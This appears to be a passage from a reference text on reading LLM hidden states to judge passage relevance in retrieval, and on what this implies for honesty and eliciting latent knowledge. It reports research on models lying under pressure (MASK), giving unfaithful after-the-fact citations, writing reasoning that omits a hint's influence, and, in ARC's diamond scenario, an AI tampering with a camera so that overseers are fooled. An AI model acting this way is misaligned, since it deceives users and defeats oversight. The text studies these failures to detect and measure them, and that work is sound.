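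Useful markers need not come from the model that answers. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, trained a small separate model to place them. It gives each token a probability of being important,

p_i = sigmoid(w·LayerNorm(h_i) / τ),

where h_i is the small model's own hidden state for the token, LayerNorm rescales it, w is a list of trained weights, and τ controls how extreme the probabilities are. The small model marks the highest-scoring tokens up to a fixed share of the text. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how well the answering model performs.

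The training uses no evidence labels and none of the answering model's hidden states. The markers still improved results on recommendation tasks and question answering, and they also helped with other answering models. They matched human evidence annotations with an F1 of up to 0.78. Giving the answering model only the marked text worked less well than keeping the full context, and it could hurt performance on questions that need several facts by removing the links between those facts. END runs the same risk when it deletes chunks.

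### Reading the signal or asking the model

Reading the internal signal has the clearest advantage over asking the model when the model labels too many passages relevant. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B labeled so many non-relevant documents relevant that its accuracy on them was worse than random guessing.

Bernardelle and colleagues found the same tendency on passages from MIRACL, half of them relevant. They told the models to reject any passage that was on topic but did not answer the query. Llama-3.1-8B still labeled 85.6% of the passages relevant and Aya-Expanse-8B 95.4%, while Qwen2.5-7B labeled only 42.5% relevant.

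A yes-or-no filter with Llama's tendency would let through many near misses. This could explain why asking the older Llama3-8B to filter raised its accuracy on the hardest password task only from 0.07 to 0.20. END avoids this problem because it ranks the chunks and keeps a fixed share. Jin and colleagues compared END only with the yes-or-no filter, so some of its advantage may come from the ranking rather than the hidden states. A fairer comparison would rank the chunks by the probability the model assigns to "yes" and keep the top 30%.

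*Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) gives another example of a readout doing better by avoiding false positives. The task was to identify which sources a question refers to, so that a search system could restrict its results to them. A probe on a small model beat a prompted GPT-3.5 by 10 percentage points. The entire gain came from questions where the correct output was an empty list. On the other questions, the probe did no better than a simple search for the sources' names.

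A system that reads hidden states also does not have to wait for the model to write a judgment, and it never receives an unusable one. On MIRACL, the researchers' program could not extract a grade from about 12% of Llama's replies.

Jin and colleagues trained one probe while Llama3-8B was instructed to answer the question and another while it was instructed to judge whether the chunk contained the answer. The second probe was only slightly better, so a probe could detect relevance without the model being asked to judge it, at least when the prompt contained a single chunk. This partly addresses a weakness in studies of relevance grading, where probes might detect the grade a model is about to write.

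### Relevance estimators inside the model

Some researchers build the relevance estimate into the model so that it can guide attention during a single run. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Making RALM Robust to Irrelevant Contexts via Layer Knowledge Guided Attention*, add special tokens to the ends of the question and of each passage, and compare the hidden states at these tokens in every layer. Each comparison produces a relevance score r and a confidence score c for passage i. The passage's weight in layer ℓ is

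α_i(ℓ) = β log(1 + H_i) log(1 + r_i) log(1 + c_i) + (1 − β) α_i(ℓ − 1).

H_i measures how widely the passage's last token spreads its attention, and β sets how much the current layer counts relative to earlier ones. The weight then scales the attention from the question to that passage, but only in the small group of heads that normally focus on the middle of the context.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 30.9% with ordinary retrieval and 35.7% with retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning. With a separate reranking model in place of the layer-by-layer estimator, it answered 50.6% correctly. Across five datasets, this replacement lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average, so most of the improvement did not depend on estimating relevance from the model's own layers.

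The paper also reports that scores fall by an average of 22 points without the part that guides attention. But the scores it gives for that version are identical to those of plain Llama with retrieval and no fine-tuning, so the 22 points seem to include the benefit of fine-tuning. The full method scored about 16 points higher on average than the fine-tuned baseline.

Shi and colleagues trained the estimator and the model on relevance labels, so their method does more than read an existing signal, and some of the relevance information may have come from that training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also combines a readout with guided attention, but its probes detect whether the context conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge.

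### Deciding whether to retrieve again

A system can also use hidden states to decide whether to retrieve more passages. In *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes some reasoning and an answer without any passages. The hidden states from several of the model's layers are averaged over this text, and probes with one hidden layer use them to estimate whether the answer is correct. If it seems wrong, the system retrieves passages and the model tries again. This repeats until the probes classify the answer as correct or the system reaches a limit.

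On 500 questions from each of five collections, Gemma-2B averaged 29.2% accuracy without retrieval, 27.4% when the system always retrieved once, and 35.8% with the probes. With the probes, the system retrieved nothing for 57% of the questions. Part of the benefit came from preserving answers the model already got right without retrieval. On HotpotQA, one round of retrieval preserved 73.8% of those answers, while Probing-RAG preserved 90.6%.

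These probes classified only about 70% of cases correctly, and Baek and colleagues trained them on whether answers were right, not on whether passages were relevant. A low score can indicate that something went wrong, but not which passage the system should have used. If the Opera House passage is already in the prompt, retrieving more passages may only add related ones that don't contain the answer.

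### What an outside system adds

The success of END shows that an outside system can use the relevance signal, but not that the model used it in its original run. The final run receives only the text of the selected chunks, so a separate search program that chose the same chunks would produce the same answers. The gain therefore measures how well the probe selects text.

In the toy model of the Opera House question, the direction that the probe reads has no effect on whether the model prefers "Utzon" or "Bradfield". An outside system could still use the probe to delete the bridge passage, so the model would have no text to copy "Bradfield" from. The answer would improve even though the model itself had never used the signal.

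SelfElicit is a less clear case, because attention is part of the computation that produces the answer. High attention to an evidence sentence means the model moved some information from that sentence to the last token, even in runs that ended in a wrong answer. That information may have been too weak to outweigh the competing text, and the markers may have strengthened it. But Li and colleagues' separately trained highlighter also worked, which shows that markers can help even when they are not derived from the answering model's own attention.

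To test whether a model uses its own relevance signal, researchers have to intervene in the run that produces the answer. Steering along unanswerability directions does this, but it changes whether the model abspains, not which passage it relies on. Shi and colleagues came closer with Llama-3.1-8B, where they changed the attention of heads that focus on the middle of the context. Accuracy fell when they redirected this attention to irrelevant passages and rose when they concentrated it on relevant ones, so attention to a passage affects the answer. However, the researchers chose where to direct the attention, so the experiment does not show that the model's own estimate of relevance normally directs it.

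## Is a model dishonest when it answers against its own relevance signal?

A model is dishonest when it states something it does not believe. If a model answers "John Bradfield" while a probe picks out the Opera House passage as relevant, the answer is dishonest only if the probe has detected a belief and the answer contradicts that belief.

### Truthfulness, honesty and lying

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system, where S is any statement:

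- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system is truthful if its beliefs are true, but it can also sincerely state false beliefs. The answer "John Bradfield" is untruthful regardless of what happens inside the model, but it is dishonest only if the model believes something else.

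Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether the AI systems of the time had beliefs, so they proposed standards that don't depend on beliefs. They define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when the system could feasibly have worked this out. They judge this by what information the system had and what current AI can understand, not by why the system made the statement. "John Bradfield" is a good example of a negligent falsehood, because the prompt contained the right name. They also redefine a "lie" by an AI as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. Such a statement would change with the speaker's interests but hardly at all with the facts.

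Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying in the ordinary way, as making a statement that differs from one's belief and intending the listener to accept it. They treat the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to deceive as its belief, provided it answers related questions consistently. Each test pairs a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false with neutral questions about the same fact. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they count the model as having no belief on the matter, so it cannot have lied. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

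Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to lie more under pressure (a correlation of −0.60 with honesty).

MASK determines a model's beliefs from its answers, so a probe's result doesn't affect whether an answer counts as a lie. A user who asks who designed the Opera House isn't pressuring the model to deceive. Under MASK's definition, the model has a false belief if it consistently answers "John Bradfield" and no belief if its answers vary, so it isn't lying in either case.

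Even if the same model named Utzon when it saw no passages, that would not show that it lied when given them, because a passage is new evidence and can change a belief. For the same reason, Ren and colleagues exclude pressure prompts that offer new evidence.

One type of MASK prompt is closer to retrieval. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. The benchmark asks no belief questions for this type because the facts are already in the prompt. Skipping them would not work with near misses, where it is unclear which passage the model has taken as the answer.

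### Does the relevance signal count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs inside the model. They set four standards for an internal representation of truth, which it can meet to varying degrees. For passage relevance, the candidate belief is "this passage answers the question".

**Accuracy.** The representation should be correct about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. The relevance signal is accurate on unrelated passages but less so on near misses. A probe might also be detecting some other property that coincides with truth in the test data. When Herrmann and Levinstein earlier retested probes for true statements on common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026)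 reports that a probe can reach perfect accuracy from the task's format alone. For relevance, the most likely such property is vocabulary that the passage shares with the question.

A coherent representation should respect logic and stay consistent under rewording. If only one of three passages answers the question, the probabilities for the three should add up to 1. Lu and colleagues' position probes always pass this test because their formula forces the probabilities to add up to 1, so passing is not evidence of coherence. The results on rewording are mixed. Relevance probes partly transfer between languages, but Jin and colleagues' probes did worse when the question came first, even though the order doesn't affect relevance.

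**Uniformity** means that the same readout should work across subjects. Readouts of answerability meet this standard fairly well, since Lavi and colleagues found directions that carried over to other datasets once they reset the threshold. The evidence is weaker for the relevance of single passages, because Jin and colleagues trained a new probe for each dataset.

**Use.** The model should rely on the representation when deciding what to write, as an agent relies on its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend something else. To run the equivalent test here, researchers would push the representation of the Opera House passage towards "does not answer the question" and check whether the model stops answering "Utzon". They have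 not shown this effect in models answering questions, so the relevance signal meets this standard least well.

A belief does not have to determine every answer. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller, so a false answer does not show that the model lacks the true belief. But the belief has to guide something the model does, even if only which false answer it gives.

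A relevance signal that met all four standards would still be a belief about a passage, not about who designed the Opera House. The answer "John Bradfield" contradicts the signal only if the model has also extracted Utzon's name from the passage and treats what the passage says as true. A false citation or a false judgment of relevance contradicts it more directly.

### The model answers from the near miss

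If the probe reliably identifies the right passage on that question, the answer is best described as a failure to use information. Otherwise, it is an ordinary error.

The answer also lacks the features of a lie as Evans and colleagues define it. Suppose someone replaces Bradfield's name in the bridge passage with an invented one, and the model gives the invented name. Its answer follows the wrong text, but nothing suggests that it serves anyone's interests.

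Evans and colleagues describe a spokesperson who tells the public something she believes, while other staff at the company know it is false. One might say that the company lied, although the spokesperson did not. The example is meant for networks of AI systems, but a single model can be similarly split when its middle layers encode the location of the right passage and its output gives a wrong name. Evans and colleagues prefer to hold the whole system to a standard of truthfulness, which avoids having to find a part whose output contradicted its own belief.

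### The model cites the near miss

Suppose the model answers "John Bradfield" and cites the bridge passage. If the name came from that passage, the citation correctly identifies its source. The mistake is treating the passage as support for the answer, and a user who reads the passage can find that mistake.

A citation misleads more when the model chose its answer first and looked for a source afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the model to make that statement. A model that names Utzon from parametric knowledge and then cites the Opera House passage gives a correct but unfaithful citation.

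Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, by copying a few words from its answer into another passage and asking the question again. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but not previously cited.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control without the added words. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

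They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct answers. The table shows the percentage of cited statements whose citation moved to a previously uncited passage after the researchers added four words to that passage.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
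| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training for correct answers did not make citations measurably more faithful, and R-Search was significantly worse than the base model on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they were trained to search for their own.

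Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. That overstates the result, because their test measures how often four planted words can change a citation, not how often citations are unfaithful in unaltered prompts. They also acknowledge that the changed citation could be innocent, since a model told to answer only from the passages has some reason to cite the cartoon summary once it contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the".

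van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to find what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. The prompt contained either a relevant sentence, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or an unrelated fact. Much depended on whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity. Changing the hidden state at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question's wording was identical in both runs. The hidden state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive, which suggests that citing may run partly in parallel with answering.

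A model that cites by matching names could easily cite a passage about another Sydney landmark. But the unrelated documents in this experiment were random facts, so matching names was enough to rule them out, and a finer check for support would have been hard to detect. The researchers also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the separation between the two processes remains a hypothesis.

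An after-the-fact citation is a false account of where an answer came from. It resembles confabulation more than lying. People who confabulate sincerely give invented reasons for what they did, and nothing indicates that the model represents the real source and hides it. But if developers rewarded citations for looking convincing to users, training could select false citations for their effect, which is close to what Evans and colleagues mean by a lie.

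### The model calls the near miss relevant

When a model labels the bridge passage relevant but the probe classifies it as irrelevant, the model's answer and its internal signal are both about the passage's relevance. If the signal is a belief, the answer meets the formal definition of dishonesty. But poor calibration is often a better explanation, because some models label almost every passage relevant.

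In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model output "yes" for all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. So the output scores already held most of the information, but "yes" always scored higher than "no".

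The same could happen with relevance. Suppose the difference between the two scores is 5 for the Opera House passage, 3 for the bridge passage and 1 for the penguins. The order is right, but the model answers "yes" for all three because every difference is above zero. A cut-off of 4 would correct both mistakes.

In the experiment, moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the scores back towards the cut-off. The version without instruction tuning also answered "yes" almost every time, so the bias did not come from training the model to please users.

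Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to separate three explanations for uninformative answers:

- If the output scores rank the items well, the answer is miscalibrated.
- If only the probe ranks them well, the output conceals the information.
- If neither does, there is no sign that the model has the information.

Only concealment, where the output scores do not reflect what a probe can read inside the model, fits the suspicion that a model is holding something back. It implies no motive, and the experiments showed little of it. The probe's advantage over the output scores fell from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. A little concealment remained, since a probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model had judged wrongly. The tasks involved logic and positions on a grid, so the share of concealment may differ for relevance.

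### The model answers until told that it may abstain

Now suppose the prompt contains only the bridge and penguin passages. The model answers "John Bradfield" when told to answer and "unanswerable" when told that it may give that reply. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern on a large scale. The first answer is best described as a guess the model made because it was told to answer.

A student who guesses in an exam that forbids blank answers is not lying, because the examiner knows the rule. A user of a RAG system usually hasn't seen the developer's instructions and may take the model's guess for a finding. If so, the user is misled, and much of the responsibility lies with whoever wrote the prompt. Evans and colleagues likewise allow for holding people responsible when their instructions make a system less truthful.

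Models that write out their reasoning are a harder case. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often show signs of recognising that a question is unanswerable and then answer it anyway. If a model writes that no passage names the designer and then answers "John Bradfield", the contradiction is visible without a probe. In these failures, the models had less confidence in abstaining than when they abstained correctly. This suggests a less sinister cause than the paper's title does, since the recognition may have been too weak to overcome a tendency to answer.

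### What written reasoning leaves out

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared written reasoning with probes in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Agreement between the two ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across three tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the task closest to retrieval, the researchers added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is (D) but I'm curious to hear what you think." To train the probe, they ran each question with and without the hint and labelled the model as influenced if the hint made the hinted answer much more probable. The probe therefore detects whether the hint affected the answer, whereas a relevance probe detects only a property of a passage. The table gives percentages of all responses.

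| Model | Influenced, admitted | Influenced, not admitted | Not influenced, but claimed | Not influenced, not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 27.0 | 4.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.7 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0 | 29.9 | 2.0 | 59.1 |

The written reasoning mentioned an influence in only 23% to 29% of the cases where the probe detected one. Some mismatches are probably probe errors, since the probe was 83% to 91% accurate on new examples, depending on the task. These errors could explain most of the 19% of mismatches for Qwen, but not all of the 32% for Llama and Gemma.

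A near miss could influence an answer in the same way, and the reasoning might not mention it. MASK counts only false statements as lies, so the omission would not be one. But if the reasoning gives a different basis for the answer, it misdescribes how the model reached the answer.

Hong and colleagues then trained the models with a reward for agreement between reasoning and probe, which two of their three methods combined with a reward for correct answers. On the hint task, the best method raised the agreement score from 0.57–0.60 to 0.69–0.73, while accuracy fell by at most 0.015. Qwen3-8B's reports became more accurate mainly because it less often claimed to be influenced by hints that had not affected its answer, so the higher score does not mean that the models confessed more.

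### Arguments for and against the charge of dishonesty

The case for calling a model dishonest is strongest when it answers unanswerable questions. The model internally represents that the question is unanswerable, and adding one sentence to the prompt is enough to get it to use that information. The information also has some effect on behaviour without the added sentence, since Slobodkin and colleagues made Flan-UL2 abstain less often by erasing it. In MASK, Ren and colleagues infer belief in much the same way, by asking again in a different setting and comparing the answers. They build the intent to mislead into their scenarios and do not look for it in the model. Anyone who accepts their judgments of dishonesty needs a reason not to call a similar change of answer dishonest here.

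One reason is that MASK's prompts give the model a motive to state a particular falsehood, and its answers shift towards that falsehood. An instruction to answer gives it no motive to choose one name over another, and "John Bradfield" gets into the answer because it is in the prompt.

Rewording the prompt can easily bring out the information, which also counts against calling the model dishonest. An answer that changes with the wording of a neutral prompt suggests that the model has no settled belief, and under MASK's rules a model without a consistent belief cannot lie. With Flan-T5, even the wording of the suggested refusal mattered. The relevance signal also may not guide answers in the way a belief would.

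On present evidence, the case against calling the model dishonest is stronger. None of the four cases shows a model choosing a falsehood because of what it represents as true, and calling the wrong answers negligent doesn't require assuming anything about belief. The case for dishonesty would be stronger if a model picked the near miss more often when the wrong answer served a goal in its prompt, while its relevance signal stayed on the right passage. If altering that signal then changed which falsehood the model told, "dishonest" would be the right word.

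## What does the gap teach about eliciting latent knowledge?

When a probe picks out the passage that a model should have answered from, it recovers information that the model's output does not express. AI safety researchers want to do the same with much more consequential information, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and could use or report but does not express, and elicitation is any method that gets the model to express or use it. END and SelfElicit count as elicitation in this broad sense.

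### The diamond and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, poses the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people.

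A plan too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, because the tampering produces what the video shows.

One remedy is to train a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they cannot check. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

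- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it in human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, so correct training labels cannot distinguish them. If people make even one labelling mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake.

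Translation may also be difficult in itself. A person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault", while the predictor might represent only what is at each point in space. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced this work, calls mapping between the two models of the world the core difficulty.

A relevance probe is a very simple reporter, trained on human labels to read a model's hidden states. A direct translator would report whether the model represents the passage as answering the question, while a human simulator would report whether an annotator would grade the passage relevant.

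Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal if they could think of a plausible way for it to fail. The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new proposals, received 197 and awarded $274,000. Its own research moved towards anomaly detection. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that it will only appear to. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of a wider plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

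### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
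2. Run both through the model and record the hidden states.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the last word alone no longer separates them.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

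The term in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term rewards confidence, since a probe could otherwise reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 every time. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after calibration, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The CCS loss does not specify which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible accuracies.

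"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tests prompts that begin with wrongly answered questions, which are meant to encourage more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, which reads the same model's hidden states, went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

### Objections to contrast-consistent search

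In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature h of a question, such as whether its text mentions Sydney, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives a loss of zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. A probe for "mentions Sydney" therefore minimizes the loss as well as a probe for truth does.

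The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then classified the reviews no better than chance. In many runs, CCS instead separated the two added words perfectly. When the prompt included a character named Alice and her opinion of each review, the methods predicted her opinion rather than the reviewer's.

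The second experiment is closer to retrieval because a near-miss passage also puts a claim into the prompt that the model has to represent to read the passage. An unsupervised probe could so find what the passage asserts before it finds what is true or what answers the question.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the pairs by their most prominent features and then normalises each group separately, to stop those features from dominating. This helps only if the groups capture the unwanted feature and not the wanted one.

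### Models trained to answer wrongly

A labelled probe can be tested more strictly on a model that has learned when to be wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models of 0.4 to 12 billion parameters on 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the difference between Bob's and Alice's performance a probe recovered:

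recovered share = (AUROC of probe − AUROC for Bob) / (AUROC for Alice − AUROC for Bob).

The best probe recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between Bob and Alice. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice. Probes worked best on middle layers, and those on later layers sometimes reproduced the wrong output.

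CCS recovered 54% in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15%. Its main attraction is that it can learn from unlabelled questions, but here those questions made it worse.

One of the 12 datasets, SciQ, resembles the near-miss problem. The prompt contains a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and Bob accepts the answer if it appears anywhere in the passage. Bob would accept "John Bradfield" for the same reason. The probe that did best overall recovered only 40% on SciQ, its lowest score apart from two datasets where Alice and Bob performed too similarly to compare meaningfully. The models also behaved similarly for Alice and Bob on SciQ, so the 40% is uncertain, but it gives no reason to expect the 75% average to hold for near misses.

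### The state of elicitation in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS, other unsupervised methods and probes trained on easy questions. They used Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and chose data less convenient than the usual benchmarks. No method was reliable under any of three conditions, all of which can arise in retrieval.

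**Methods can pick up a feature more prominent than truth.** When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. With passages, the more prominent feature is likely to be a shared topic.

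One task was to spot malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. No method trained on those examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. Search results are also imbalanced, since most retrieved passages do not answer the question.

The methods were almost as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths. In retrieval, the equivalent is a passage that could reasonably be judged relevant or irrelevant.

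Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy data with unlabelled hard data, only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues add that such failures may go unnoticed where nobody has labels. Searching for a concept without labels also has limits. The earlier method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did no better than guessing when the hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun, which is not part of a model's concept of a good poem.

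Elicitation works better when the model demonstrably has the knowledge and researchers are free to ask for it in unusual ways. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally give true ones. Earlier work, including *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used models that researchers had trained to keep a secret. Secrets may be easier or harder to draw out of these models than out of ordinary ones.

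On 90 questions, three techniques most reliably made two Qwen3 models more truthful: leaving out the usual chat format, showing the models examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning them on honest answers about other subjects. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including Qwen3.5-397B, but no technique removed all the false answers. Asking the censored model to judge its own response detected false answers nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run.

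So reading hidden states is not always better than asking the model, as the Qwen models' relevance grades already suggested. Some researchers now try to combine the two approaches. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first one leaves out, while other recent methods train a separate decoder to describe hidden states in words.

### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

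None of these experiments measures how much more a model knows than it can express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a definition that does. For a question q, they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and a function S that scores answers using information from the model. Knowledge is then the share of pairs in the right order:

K(q; S) = (pairs where S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs).

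The stricter measure K* equals 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. An external score may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, without giving them passages to consult. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The external scores were the model's probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and its probability of "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

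The table shows one question put to Gemma: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
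| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe put all eight pairs in the right order, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would have rejected all six answers, including the two correct ones. K measures only order, so a badly placed cut-off does not affect it. This makes K a better basis for comparison than written relevance grades.

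The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four types of question. Its average relative advantage over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking "True or false?" was always the best external method, which shows that the models could recognise many answers they were unlikely to write.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that the model never produced a differently worded correct answer and that it gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

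A preference for answers to which the model assigns high probability would not explain the probe's results. The probe might have learned this preference, because its correct training examples were the model's default answers and its incorrect ones came from random sampling. But the preference would have lowered the ranking of the missing answers, to which the model assigned extremely low probability. A stronger reservation is that the probe was trained on labelled examples while the external scores had no training, so a classifier trained on several output probabilities together might have closed part of the gap.

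Choosing the answer the probe scored highest of the 1,000 sampled raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. Much of the hidden knowledge therefore could not be used, because the model never generated the correct answer in those samples.

### The same measure for passages

Retrieval avoids that last problem, because the prompt already contains all the candidates. The definition below is this reference's own adaptation. For a question with a set R of relevant passages and a set N of near misses,

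K(q; S) = (pairs with S(relevant) > S(near miss)) / (|R| × |N|).

Suppose a prompt for the Opera House question has two relevant passages and three near misses, which makes six pairs of one relevant passage and one near miss. The scores are invented. One external score is the probability that the model says "yes" when asked whether the passage answers the question. The other is the probability that the model cites the passage with its answer.

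| Passage | Type | Probe | "Yes" | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
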